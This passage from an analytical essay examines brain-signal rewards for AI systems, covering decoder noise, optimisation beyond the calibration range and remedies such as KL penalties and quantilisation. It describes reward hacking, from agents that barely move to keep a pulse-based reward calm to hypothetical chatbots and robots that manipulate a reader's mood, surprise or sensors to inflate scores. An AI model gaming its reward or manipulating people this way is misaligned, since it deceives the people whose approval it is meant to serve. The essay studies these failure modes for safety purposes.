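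In the full system, a person looks at an image and the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied. If this probability is at least 0.5, the system accepts the image. Otherwise a multimodal language model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes another, up to five times. With Stable Diffusion XL, the share of satisfactory images rose from 3.33% for first images to 27.62% for final ones. With GPT-4o Image, it rose from 64.76% to 92.38%. Five people judged the images, so these figures do not depend on the decoder's estimates.

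The same decoder's approvals are much less reliable with a weak generator than with a strong one. Of 1,000 first images from Stable Diffusion XL, about 33 are satisfactory. If the decoder is right 80.68% of the time for good and bad images alike, it accepts 27 of the 33 satisfactory images and 187 of the 967 bad ones, so only about 13% of the accepted images are satisfactory. Of 1,000 first images from GPT-4o Image, it accepts 522 good ones and 68 bad ones, so 88% of the accepted images are satisfactory.

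Repeated attempts make a false acceptance more likely, because the loop stops the first time the decoder accepts an image. If all the images are bad and the decoder's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one in five attempts is 1 − 0.8068⁵, or about 66%.

Zhang and colleagues compared final images only with first images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the brain signal. They report no control in which the language model rewrote prompts equally often without EEG. The decoder's output determines only whether to continue. The language model bases its changes on the prompt and the image, so it might improve the images even if a coin toss determined when to stop. Rewriting alone could also produce the steady rise in ratings over successive rounds, which the researchers take as evidence of guidance by EEG.

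A rough calculation helps separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. Suppose that rewriting never helped, so that every new image had the same chance of being satisfactory as the first. Selection by the decoder would then raise the success rate of Stable Diffusion XL from 3% to about 10%, well below the measured 28%. It would raise GPT-4o Image's rate from 65% to about 88%, close to the measured 92%. Rewriting therefore probably produced most of the gain for the weak generator, while selection could explain most of it for the strong one. But this calculation treats successive images as independent. A prompt that fails once with a generator will often fail again, so selection probably contributed less than the calculation suggests. The success rates also need checking, because the paper's appendix gives 70–75% for the strongest generators, while the main results give 92–95%.

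The accuracy figure is also probably too high for everyday use. Participants rated each image twice, and the researchers dropped trials in which the two ratings disagreed, reasoning that an undecided person does not produce a clear error response. That is a sensible way to get clean training data, but a working system would have to handle undecided people too. It would also need another way to time the recording for users who cannot press a button.

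### When a machine learns from many noisy rewards

A robot that learns from thousands of readings can tolerate a worse decoder than a system that acts on one. Suppose that the decoder judges both right and wrong actions correctly 80% of the time and gives a reward of 1 when it finds no error. An action that is right with probability q then earns, on average,

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

At 60% accuracy, the average is 0.4 + 0.2q. The better action still earns more, but the difference is a third as large, so the learner needs roughly nine times as many trials to detect it. Random misreadings therefore slow learning but don't change which action the learner eventually learns to choose.

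This may be partly why weak decoders helped in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Suzie Kim, 2025), which trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles, with decoded EEG as part of the reward. Some of the 12 decoders, one per person, were barely better than chance. Even so, above-chance decoding was often enough for the arm to do about as well as one trained with a detailed hand-written reward, though better decoding generally went with better results. The reward also included success and collisions, so the task wasn't defined by the EEG alone. The EEG came from an existing dataset of people watching a real robot, and nobody watched the simulated arm.

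The weight of the signal matters as well. With the same kind of task and data, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the reward

r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

where r_env is the reward for success and avoiding collisions, and p is the decoder's probability that the observer perceives an error. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without EEG, 37% with α at 0.3 and 14% with α at 0.5. The spread around each average was between 32 and 45 percentage points, so the differences are tentative.

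The paper attributes the drop at 0.5 to amplified noise. But noise alone should make learning slow and erratic, and the paper describes the arm as overly cautious, with the fewest collisions on average. A systematic effect would explain this caution better. The arm earned a little reward at every step where p was below 0.5, so with a large α it could do well by keeping away from the can.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello and colleagues added noise to a decoder on purpose. They used fNIRS recordings of 21 people who had watched or steered a robot as it fetched and placed a cube. The decoder classified the robot's actions as optimal or not, with an F1 score of 0.67 to 0.72. (F1 combines the share of cases that a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and chance here was 0.50.)

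A simulated robot then learned from the recorded actions. In different versions, the decoder's output altered the reward, the priority for replaying an experience, or the Q-value, the algorithm's estimate of the total future reward from an action. The baseline robot learned from the same actions without the brain data, a kind of control that the image experiment lacked. Altering the Q-value helped most, while altering the reward left performance close to the baseline.

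When the researchers flipped the decoder's outputs at random, the gains over the baseline from altered Q-values shrank. They concluded that the gains came from the brain signal, which is probably partly right. But at a noise level of 0.5, the two-class decoder for people who only watched did about as well as a three-class decoder, which beat the baseline in most conditions. Flipping a two-class output half the time makes it random, so some of the gain may have had another source, such as the decoder's confidence, which the method also fed into the Q-value.

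Noise made no difference when the decoder altered the reward, but altering the reward had produced no clear gain even without noise. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much noise a reward based on brain signals can tolerate.

### What the calibration labels record

A decoder can only be as good as its calibration labels. Researchers assign these labels to the recordings used for training, and the labels do not always reflect the person's own judgement.

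Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. They paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and trained a decoder, built on the language model Llama-3-8B, to score the positive sentence higher. The decoder was right on 79.3% of pairs from the text alone. Adding EEG raised accuracy to 82.9%, while adding random numbers instead lowered it to 75.4%. The EEG therefore contained some information that the decoder had not extracted from the text, enough to remove about one in six of its mistakes. The 3.6-point gain over text alone is a fairer measure of the EEG's contribution than the larger gap between EEG and random numbers, which includes the harm done by useless inputs.

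Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write more positive reviews. The method, direct preference optimisation, makes preferred texts more likely and rejected ones less likely. On a matched set of 506 pairs, the trained model did about as well as one trained on human ratings, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Both the decoder and the comparison treat positive sentiment as preference. The labels came from a public collection of sentences sorted by sentiment, and the readers' task was to identify that sentiment. Nobody asked whether they liked the sentences. A reader can recognise that a review is gushing and still find it silly. With more training pairs, the model wrote praise more consistently, even after a hostile opening. When one opening asked whether we really need a 77-minute film, the model continued with "Absolutely!" The exercise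 was designed to produce praise, but in a system meant to learn approval this would be a systematic error, and more data would reinforce it.

The fNIRS experiment has the same weakness, which Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge. Their labels record whether the robot acted well by the standard of near-optimal software, not whether the participant thought it had. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, which introduced the dataset, reports that the researchers made the robot fail at some point in an episode, either by sending it towards the wrong place or by moving its joints at random so that it jerked or dropped the block. They labelled its actions from then on as failures, whether or not the participant had noticed anything. A decoder trained on these labels might respond partly to startling movements. The image experiment has the best labels of the three because participants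 rated the outputs themselves, though a quick rating is not the same as approval after careful thought.

### Muscles, eyes and drift

The body and the equipment can also produce recurring errors. Muscle activity is a particular danger in EEG because its signal at the scalp is much stronger than the brain's. Zhang and colleagues' decoder was most accurate on EEG from one to two seconds before the button press and became less accurate as the press approached. Electrodes over the areas that control movement also contributed least. The hand movement itself is therefore an unlikely source of the result.

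Eye movements are harder to rule out. Accuracy fell most, to 75.88%, when the researchers removed the frontal electrodes, which they attribute to the prefrontal cortex's role in judgement. But those electrodes are also closest to the eyes and forehead muscles, and people may well scan a picture with the wrong number of coins differently from a correct one. The paper describes filtering out certain frequencies but no step to remove eye movements.

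Drift is a slow change in the readings over a session, for example because a headband slips or a person tires. It can look like a real signal when good and bad outputs come in long runs, as they did in the fNIRS recordings. The researchers cut those recordings into windows that were generally five to seven seconds long and started one or two seconds apart. If overlapping windows appear in both the training set and the test set, a decoder can score well by recognising when in the session each window was recorded.

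An AI system optimised on these signals can learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones, because random errors don't depend on its output. For example, it can learn to produce pictures that make people's eyes move in the way that is scored as approval.

### Remedies for noise

The most direct remedy is to measure each output several times and average the scores. Averaging k independent measurements reduces the noise variance to Var(noise)/k. In the earlier example, nine measurements per output raise b from 0.25 to 0.75, and the best of 100 outputs is worth 2.17 instead of 1.25. If the developer used the same 900 measurements to test 900 outputs once each, the winner would be worth only about 1.6. When a signal is this noisy, it is often better to test fewer outputs and measure each one more times.

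The image system could likewise require two favourable readings before accepting an image. With independent errors, the share of satisfactory images among those accepted from Stable Diffusion XL's first attempts would rise from 13% to about 38%, but the system would reject 35% of the good images instead of 19%. The second reading doesn't help if the decoder misreads a bad image the same way each time. Repetition may also weaken the ErrP, because an error surprises people less the second time.

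Measuring different people avoids that difficulty and supplies more training data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 text comparisons were little better than chance. That threshold may not apply to brain signals, but the image experiment had only 1,300 trials before exclusions. Because brains and sensor placements differ, a decoder trained on some people may work less well on others. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, the F1 score for people watching the robot fell from 0.72 to 0.54 when the researchers tested the decoder on people outside the training data. Further training on a fifth of a new person's data raised it only to 0.57. Averaging over people also treats differences in taste as noise.

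Shrinkage means multiplying each score by its b, which gives the output's expected approval. If every output has been measured equally well, this corrects the predicted approval but leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one output scores 3 with a single person and another averages 1.5 over nine people. With the variances above, shrinkage reduces these scores to 0.75 and about 1.13, so the developer should choose the second output. The same reasoning supports giving a noisy brain signal a small weight when combining it with a more reliable rating.

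A developer can also combine different signals. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that aggregating several proxies could reduce the variance of the error, but the benefit depends on how far the errors agree. For the average of two equally noisy signals whose errors have a correlation of r, the noise variance is

Var(noise) × (1 + r) / 2

Averaging two signals that each have a noise variance of 3 reduces the variance to 1.5 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 2.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Pulse and skin conductance both rise with arousal, so their errors will often be correlated. A spoken rating is better to combine with EEG because the two share fewer sources of error.

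Collecting fresh ratings during training, a common precaution in RLHF, does not replace any of these measures. Gao and colleagues calculate that it reduces other kinds of over-optimisation but not the regressional kind, because the new ratings are as noisy as the old ones.

None of this removes an error that all the measurements share. If part of the error is the same for every person and every repetition, then

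Var(error) = Var(shared) + Var(random) / k

and only the last term shrinks as k grows. Suppose that the noise variance of 3 in the example consisted of 1 shared and 2 random. Even with unlimited measurements, b would not exceed 0.5, and the best of 100 outputs would be worth at most 1.77. A thousand patients who read that a dangerous mole is harmless may all feel relieved, and averaging their responses would only measure that relief more precisely.

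## What happens when an AI searches for stimuli outside the range where the signal was calibrated?

Averaging a thousand readings makes a score more precise, but only for outputs like those the developer has checked. An image generator that optimises the score will drift away from those outputs, as the generator in the earlier example did when it switched from holiday photographs to stripes. This drift can be a mistake in two different ways.

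The score may be wrong because the decoder or signal predictor, extrapolating from photographs, greatly overestimates how strongly the viewer's brain responds to the stripes. This is an error between response and score (M − R). Alternatively, the response may be misleading because the brain responds strongly to something the viewer does not approve of, which is an error between considered approval and response (R − G).

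Suppose the model predicts a brain response of 3.0 to the pattern, but the viewer's considered approval is 0.2. If her actual response is 0.4, almost all of the error is in the prediction, and a developer who measures her response will discover it. If her response is 3.0, the prediction is correct, and the error is in using her response as a measure of her approval. A developer could not find that error by improving the model or by measuring a real viewer's response.

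Measuring a person's response does not correct errors in the decoder. An unfamiliar stimulus may evoke an unfamiliar EEG pattern, which the decoder then misinterprets even if the sensor records it accurately. The developer then needs new recordings with new labels.

### Images made for single neurons

Neuroscientists have run this kind of search for years, for reasons unrelated to approval. To learn what a neuron responds to, they look for the image that makes it fire most. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a neural network to create images that pushed neurons in a monkey's visual cortex beyond their naturally occurring activity levels.

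Their short early version, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2018), describes the method. The team implanted electrodes in area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, in two macaques and showed them 640 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They ran the same images through AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and built a signal predictor for each recording site by fitting a regression from the network's internal activity to the site's firing rate. They could calculate how each pixel affected the predicted rate, so they started from random pixels and adjusted them in 700 small steps, each of which raised the prediction. They did this five times per site, from different random starts, and showed the resulting images to the monkeys.

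At 41 of 62 sites, at least one of the five images produced more firing than any of the 640 originals. Images for the same site looked alike even when they began from different noise. When the team tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours at baseline, only 19 of the 62 target sites exceeded their natural maximum. A strong response is easier to produce than a specific one, and an approval signal would have to be specific.

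A predictor of neural responses can be accurate on ordinary pictures and much less accurate on unusual ones, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary pictures would miss the problem. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) compared predictions for naturalistic images with predictions for synthetic images, which showed abstract shapes and no nameable object. They used recordings from visual area V4 in three macaques and kept only neurons that responded consistently. With a predictor built on ResNet50, an image-recognition network, the correlation between predicted and actual responses exceeded 0.6 for 85% of neurons on naturalistic images and never fell below 0.4. On synthetic images, it exceeded 0.6 for only 38% of neurons and fell below 0.4 for 40%.

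Researchers can avoid the predictor's errors by using the neuron's measured response to guide the search. *XDream* describes one such method, which combines an image generator with a search algorithm that needs only a score for each image. In 2019, Ponce and colleagues applied it to neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. The resulting images combined shapes, colours and textures. Some resembled animals or familiar people, and others resembled nothing recognisable.

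In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, researchers ran two such searches side by side, each with its own generator. They showed a monkey each image for 100 milliseconds, took the neuron's average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds as the score, and let the algorithms propose the next batch. The score is the neuron's measured response rather than a model's prediction, so noise is its only source of error. The generator still limits what the search can find. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, one widely used generator can produce countless combinations of contours, spots and textures that need not look like any object.

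Similar methods work with people, though fMRI averages over many thousands of neurons. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, researchers used the average of eight people's predictors to rank 72,000 photographs and kept the 40 with the highest predicted response in a given brain region. They also generated synthetic images to produce a high predicted response. The responses they measured matched the intended ones well.

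These experiments all measured visual signals. The rapid firing of a V4 neuron at a curved edge, for example, does not indicate whether the monkey likes the picture. The experiments therefore show that an optimiser can drive brain responses beyond their usual range, but not that it can do the same to approval.

### Sentences that drive the language network

Language is closer to what chatbots produce. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) searched for sentences that would raise or lower activity in the language network, a set of mostly left-hemisphere brain areas that respond specifically to language.

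Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers fitted a regression to predict the readers' average brain response from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, a language model. On sentences outside the training data, predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38, where noise in the recordings limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.56. The researchers then ranked about 1.8 million sentences from large collections of text by predicted response and kept the 250 highest and 250 lowest. They mixed these with the original 1,000 sentences and showed them to three new people.

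The top sentences raised the response by 86% relative to the original ones, and the bottom sentences reduced it by 98%. The effect depended on the experiment's design. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of the same type, the top group was only 13% above the original sentences and the bottom group 57% below. Even so, the model's extrapolation got the direction right for both groups in people whose data it was not trained on, though many of its predictions lay far outside the range of the training sentences.

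The winning sentences included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Buy sell signals remains a particular." The sentences that suppressed activity included "We were sitting on the couch." To find out why, Tuckute and colleagues had thousands of other people rate the sentences. Brain responses were stronger for surprising and unfamiliar sentences and weaker for those that were easy to picture. They were strongest for moderately grammatical and plausible sentences, which resemble language enough for the network to process them but are odd enough to make this difficult. More positive sentences drew slightly weaker responses, with a correlation of −0.15 among the original sentences.

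An AI system with this signal as its reward would therefore learn to write strange, slightly broken sentences. The score would be accurate, because readers' brains do respond more strongly to them. But nobody measured whether the readers approved of these sentences, and it is hard to imagine a user preferring "Buy sell signals remains a particular." as an answer.

A smaller experiment by the same team probably shows the other kind of mistake. The researchers changed random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted brain response, rather than ranking existing sentences. Two people then read the altered sentences. Those meant to raise the response raised it by 57%, but those meant to lower it did not. The researchers think this was most likely because the altered sentences often read like lists of words, which were absent from the predictor's training data.

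The two searches used the same predictor, but the one limited to existing sentences succeeded at both tasks. That search kept 250 sentences out of 1.8 million, which corresponds to 8.9 nats, slightly more than best-of-10,000. How far a search can go before the score fails therefore depends on the kind of candidates as well as their number.

### Faces, smiles and the amygdala

Spapé and colleagues (2021) came much closer to optimising for approval in *Brain-Computer Interface for Generating Personally Attractive Images*. They recorded the EEG of 30 people looking at artificial faces, used the recordings to estimate which faces each person found attractive, and generated new faces to match. In a double-blind test, participants generally rated these faces as more attractive than matched controls, so optimising for a brain signal gave people something they liked.

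Several features of the experiment made this outcome likely. The generator could only make faces, so the search stayed near the stimuli on which the researchers had recorded EEG. The recordings came from the person whose taste mattered, and the system made only limited use of them before asking for an explicit rating. Finding a face attractive is also largely an immediate reaction, so the response was unlikely to be misleading. Good medical advice, by contrast, has to do more than produce a favorable immediate reaction.

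In a similar study from 2018, Jaques and colleagues trained a drawing model on people's facial reactions, including smiles. Its sketches then elicited significantly more positive expressions from a separate group, as McDuff and Kapoor (2018) recount in *Visceral Machines*. Testing on new people makes it less likely that the model had merely exploited an error in the original recordings, but people may also smile because a bad drawing amuses them.

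Other work targets emotion more directly. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* fitted models to predict the response of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, and evolved images to maximise the predicted response of the whole structure or one of its parts. An image that maximises the predicted response might not have the same effect on a living amygdala. In a 2019 Medical Xpress article, Bashivan suggested that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion could one day help to treat mood disorders. A model that good could also be used to drive feelings for other purposes.

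### A car rewarded for calm

McDuff and Kapoor trained an agent with a reward function that included a predicted body signal. They wanted a self-driving car to learn from how a human driver's body reacts to danger before a crash, because a penalty for the crash itself comes too late and too rarely for the car to learn much from it.

Four licensed drivers each steered a simulated car around a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled or anxious, the body diverts blood away from the fingers, and the pulse wave there becomes smaller. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the height of this wave from the driver's view, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which low values meant stress. They trained it on the first three quarters of each recording and tested it on the rest, where its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19. The network predicted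 more stress near walls and in tight turns, even when no collision followed.

A simulated car then learned to drive by trial and error, with the reward

r_total = w · r_task + (1 − w) · r_pulse

where r_task was for speed, distance or reaching a goal, r_pulse was the predicted height of the pulse wave, and each collision brought a large penalty. With w at 0.25, the car learned faster than it did from the task reward alone. It also did better than a car with a simple reward for keeping away from walls in place of the pulse, so the predictor had probably picked up more than distance.

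When the weight on the pulse was too high, the car avoided collisions by hardly moving. This is a small, clear case of a misleading response. A person sitting in a car that barely moves would probably be calm, so the score may well have been accurate. But all four drivers had been trying to find the exit, and calm is a sign of good driving among people who are trying to get somewhere. The agent scored well on calm while hardly driving. Increasing the share of task reward changed this behavior, which a better pulse predictor would not have done.

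McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the influence of the pulse over time, with w = 1 − 1/N in episode N. The first episode used only the predicted pulse, and by episode 95 it made up less than 2% of the reward. This car went longer without a collision than the one with w fixed at 0.25. The schedule used the signal while the car still drove poorly and phased it out as the driving improved. The same approach might suit other approval signals, but the signal then has little influence on the final behaviour.

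The experiment doesn't show how accurate the predictor remained during training. An untrained car probably steers into places that experienced drivers avoid, and the predictor had to score the views from those places too. McDuff and Kapoor measured the agent's driving by task reward and time without a collision, but did not record the pulse of anyone watching it.

### When a predictor replaces the person

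Training an AI on a signal predictor carries a risk that is absent when a person wears the headset, because the optimiser can query the predictor any number of times and nobody has checked the scores. A reader who needs ten seconds per sentence could read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so she would need 625 days to read the 1.8 million sentences that Tuckute and colleagues ranked. This slowness is a nuisance to developers, but it also limits how many outputs a search can find that score well only by error.

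A predictor also lets the optimiser calculate which changes to a stimulus would raise the predicted response. In the V4 experiments, the researchers did this for every pixel. An optimiser that uses this calculation follows the predictor's errors as readily as its correct predictions. The same calculation can't be done on a person's brain, and search methods that work with live neurons must try images one batch at a time.

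Repetition can also make the predicted response differ from the real one. Someone who reads the same compliment for the fiftieth time is likely to be bored or irritated. A predictor that scores each output separately gives the fiftieth compliment the same score as the first, so training can converge on a single phrase.

The recordings behind these predictors also cover very little of what a general AI system produces. Tuckute and colleagues used six-word sentences, McDuff and Kapoor used a maze, and the image work used photographs. In 2025, d'Ascoli and colleagues introduced TRIBE, a much larger predictor that estimates activity across the brain from video, sound and text, but they fitted it to fMRI recordings of people watching films and television. Such recordings may be excellent for predicting how someone will respond to a film scene, but they include no examples of a person learning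 that a reassuring answer was false.

Donoso hopes that brain data could make foundation models more reliable in new and ambiguous situations, where preference training often fails. This could be harder if a signal predictor replaces real recordings, because the predictor has the least data on new situations.

### How remedies limit the search

The simplest precaution, which follows from the sentence experiment, is to have the system choose among existing outputs instead of editing one freely until the score rises. This prevents many wrong scores, but it does nothing about a bad output already in the collection, and it rules out most uses of a generative model. The remaining remedies let the system generate new outputs and restrain the search in other ways.

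Suppose an image generator produces a striped pattern once in 10,000 images on average. People dislike the pattern, but it scores 10, while nearly all other images score 0. Picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 images then selects a striped pattern with a probability of 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

**KL penalty.** If training finds the best possible balance between the score and the penalty in Donoso's formula, the reference model's probability for each output x, π_ref(x), changes to

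π(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(M(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, the pattern becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to an ordinary image, and makes up 69% of all outputs. With β at 2, the factor is only e^5, or about 148, and the pattern's share falls to 1.5%. The price is that the stronger penalty also holds back real improvements. A better image with a score of 2 would become 7.4 times as likely as an ordinary one with β at 1, but only 2.7 times with β at 2.

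A KL penalty limits both wrong scores and misleading responses, because it works the same way whatever is wrong with the pattern. But it keeps the model close to its starting point, which may be far from the calibration range. If the developer calibrated a decoder on photographs and the reference model draws cartoons, the system is outside the range before training begins. The size of a change also doesn't reliably predict its effect on the response. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared random and carefully chosen alterations to neurons' preferred stimuli. The random alterations changed the pixels less, but produced only 55% of the response that the chosen ones did.

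**Quantilisation.** Jessica Taylor proposed this method in 2016. Instead of taking the output with the highest score, the system picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference model's outputs. Within that fraction, each output becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and outside it the probability drops to zero. For any harm that cannot be negative, this gives a guarantee:

average harm after selection ≤ (average harm before selection) / q

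With q at 1%, no output can become more than 100 times as likely, so the striped pattern makes up at most 1% of selections instead of 63%. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know that the pattern exists, or whether its high score comes from the predictor or from the viewer's visual cortex.

Quantilisation is safer, but it gives up some approval when the score is good. In the earlier example of a noisy score, with a correlation of 0.5 between score and approval, the best of 10,000 outputs had an approval of about 1.9, compared with about 1.3 for a random choice from the top 1%. It takes around 100 draws to find one output in the top 1%, so quantilisation would need a lot of computation for long answers or videos.

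Quantilisation protects people against bad outputs that score well only if the original model rarely produces them. Suppose one answer in 100 gives a patient false reassurance, and these answers evoke the greatest relief. The top 1% of answers could then consist entirely of false reassurance.

A developer can cap scores by treating every score above some limit, such as the highest score that the calibration data support, as equal to that limit. With a cap of 5 and β at 1, the striped pattern's share falls from 69% to 1.5%, the same as with the stronger KL penalty. But the better image, with a score of 2, keeps its full advantage.

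But with a cap, the system can no longer distinguish a good output from an excellent one if both score above it. A cap also works only when the bad output has an unusually high score. A decoder that reports a probability has a natural limit of 1, yet it may assign 0.99 to a pattern it has never seen. Caps limit the effect of misleading responses as well as wrong scores, but only when the response is extreme. A cap would not have made McDuff and Kapoor's car drive, because a calm pulse is within the normal range.

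**Penalties for uncertainty.** Several predictors trained in different ways tend to agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on strange ones. A developer can use that disagreement to reduce the score:

M_cautious = average prediction − k · (standard deviation of the predictions)

If five predictors give a familiar image an average of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its cautious score is 0.65 when k is 1. A striped pattern with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.30 gets 0.60, so the familiar image ranks higher.

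Penalizing disagreement between predictors helps only when the scores are wrong. If the stripes do excite the visual cortex, good predictors will all predict that, and there will be no penalty. The penalty also discourages outputs that are unusual and good. Ren and Bashivan found that different networks made different errors and that combining them gave more accurate predictions, which supports this approach. But the penalty works only if the predictors disagree where they are wrong, and predictors fitted to the same recordings may make the same mistake.

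The choice of network can also help. Ren and Bashivan tested 38 networks and found that predictors built on adversarially robust ones, which had learned to withstand small deliberate changes to an image, often did better on synthetic stimuli. A network's score on standard object recognition tests, even those with unfamiliar images, was not a reliable guide to how well it would predict neural responses outside their usual range. A developer therefore has to test the predictor on brain responses to optimised stimuli.

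The most direct remedy for a wrong score is to stop after a little optimisation, show the new outputs to people, record their responses and refit the predictor before continuing. If the viewers' brains respond weakly to the striped pattern, the refitted predictor will score it lower. Each round requires new recordings, and the optimiser may soon find another error in the refitted predictor. Tuckute and colleagues needed nine scanning sessions to test their sentences on three people in a single round.

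Refitting a predictor only to the AI's latest outputs may also make it less accurate on ordinary outputs that it used to score correctly. When Ren and Bashivan fitted predictors to responses to synthetic images alone, predictions for synthetic images improved, but almost none of that accuracy carried over to naturalistic ones. A developer should therefore keep the old recordings when adding new ones.

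More brain recordings don't help when the brain's response is itself misleading. Recording more people as they read "Buy sell signals remains a particular." would only add evidence that such sentences excite the language network. To find out whether people approve of an optimised output, the developer has to ask them after they have had time to think and have learned whatever they need to judge it. People can judge a strange sentence in a few seconds, but the woman may need to see a doctor before she can judge the answer about the mole.

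## What happens when an AI changes the causes of the signal instead of earning approval?

A chatbot can raise its score by writing a better answer or by changing the reader's state. It might tell a joke that lifts the reader's mood, or open with a warning that lowers their expectations. Better sensors give little protection against this because the decoder may already measure the reader's response correctly. Limits on strange outputs also give little protection because neither the joke nor the warning has to be unusual.

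### Where an AI can intervene

An arrow in these diagrams means that one thing affects another. The joke acts on a shared cause:

considered approval ← mood → score

A cheerful reader may take in more of an answer, and so approve of it more on reflection as well as producing a higher score. Suppose that

G = mood + other causes of approval
M = mood + other causes of the score

and that all three components are independent with a variance of 1. An output that scores two points above average is then one point above average in approval. If the chatbot learns to put every reader in the best possible mood, mood stops varying, as plainness did in the earlier example of plain wording, and what is left of the score has nothing to do with what is left of approval. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose results are correlated. A teacher who coaches general test-taking skills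 may raise both results and weaken the correlation between them.

If the joke doesn't change any judgment the reader would later stand by, then mood has no causal effect on considered approval, and the joke only inflates the score.

The robot arm that leans before a wrong movement acts on an intermediary, the viewer's surprise:

wrong movement → surprise → ErrP → score

The arm could also distract her so that she misses the movement altogether.

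An AI can also act on the body or the sensor. McDuff and Kapoor rewarded a simulated car for a strong pulse wave in the finger, which fear weakens by narrowing the blood vessels there. Warmth widens those vessels. A real car with a sensor on its passenger's finger and control of the heater would therefore have two routes to the same reward:

safe driving → calm → wider blood vessels → pulse wave
heater → wider blood vessels → pulse wave

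McDuff and Kapoor's car could not have increased its reward by using the heater, because the reward came from a predictor whose only input was the view of the road.

### Surprise and error in the ErrP

The leaning arm gains something only if an expected mistake evokes a weaker response than an unexpected one. Developers already assume this when they calibrate decoders. In *Framework for Electroencephalography-based Evaluation of User Experience* (2016), a simulated robot went the wrong way in 20% of its moves. The researchers chose that rate because they thought people might stop being surprised by more frequent errors, but they did not measure whether this happens.

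The measurements suggest that surprise has an effect separate from that of error. Many of them concern the feedback-related negativity, which follows news of an outcome and is closely related to the ErrP. *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning* describes an experiment by Oliveira and colleagues in which good and bad news evoked similarly large responses when it contradicted people's expectations. In *Cardiac and electro-cortical concomitants of social feedback processing in women*, unexpected social feedback evoked a response of −3.58 microvolts, compared with −1.99 microvolts for expected feedback, and no other effect was significant.

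Expectation also matters when people watch someone else act. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, showed people a player tracking a ball hidden under one of two moving shells. In some rounds a trick moved the ball. The observers could see this but believed the player could not, so they expected him to fail. In an earlier experiment with this game, the response was larger when the tricked player unexpectedly chose correctly than when he failed as expected. A robot that suddenly improves might be penalised in the same way.

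The 2020 results were less clear. Among 33 observers, an early response, about 160 milliseconds after the choice, was smaller when they had expected that choice more strongly. But the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. Albrecht and Bellebaum had predicted that a later response would vary with expectation, and it did not.

Surprise alone cannot explain these brain responses to errors. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews two experiments in which the machine was wrong in 40% and 50% of cases. The ErrPs looked much as they do when errors are rare, but were smaller. In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures* (Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni, 2018), errors were more common than correct actions. The 25 participants watched a virtual arm reach for a glass, and its errors still evoked the typical signs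 of error processing. In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement*, both "wrong" feedback and unexpected feedback enlarged the response, but "wrong" feedback had the stronger effect.

### When a mistake pays better than a correct movement

A simple invented model shows what this mixture means for a robot. Let p be the probability that the viewer gives to a mistake before she sees the movement, a the weight of surprise in her response, and b the weight of the error itself:

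response to a mistake = a(1 − p) + b
response to a correct movement = a · p

A robot rewarded for a weak response learns to move correctly only while the second quantity is smaller than the first, which requires

p < 1/2 + b/(2a)

With a at 0.7 and b at 0.3, the limit is about 0.71.

| Expected chance of a mistake | Response to a mistake | Response to a correct movement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
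| 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 67% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.63 |

At a 90% error rate, the viewer expects so many mistakes that a correct movement surprises her more than a mistake bothers her, so the reward favours mistakes. An untrained arm choosing at random among three movements is wrong 67% of the time. If the viewer has come to expect this, correct and wrong movements evoke almost the same response, so the signal is weakest early in training, when the arm has the most to learn. Training the arm on simulated feedback first, as Kim and colleagues did, would avoid that problem.

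The real values of a and b are unknown and probably vary between people and tasks. If b were larger than a, even a completely unexpected correct movement would evoke a weaker response than a completely expected mistake, so the reward would favour correct movements whatever the viewer expected. The model fits the smaller ErrPs at high error rates. It also fits *Relative Changes from Prior Reward Contingencies Can Constrain Brain Correlates*, in which the feedback response differed between wins and losses when people had positive expectations, but not significantly when they had negative ones.

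Leaning is a cheaper way to exploit surprise than a bad reputation. Suppose an arm makes mistakes in 20% of its movements without warning. The viewer's average response is

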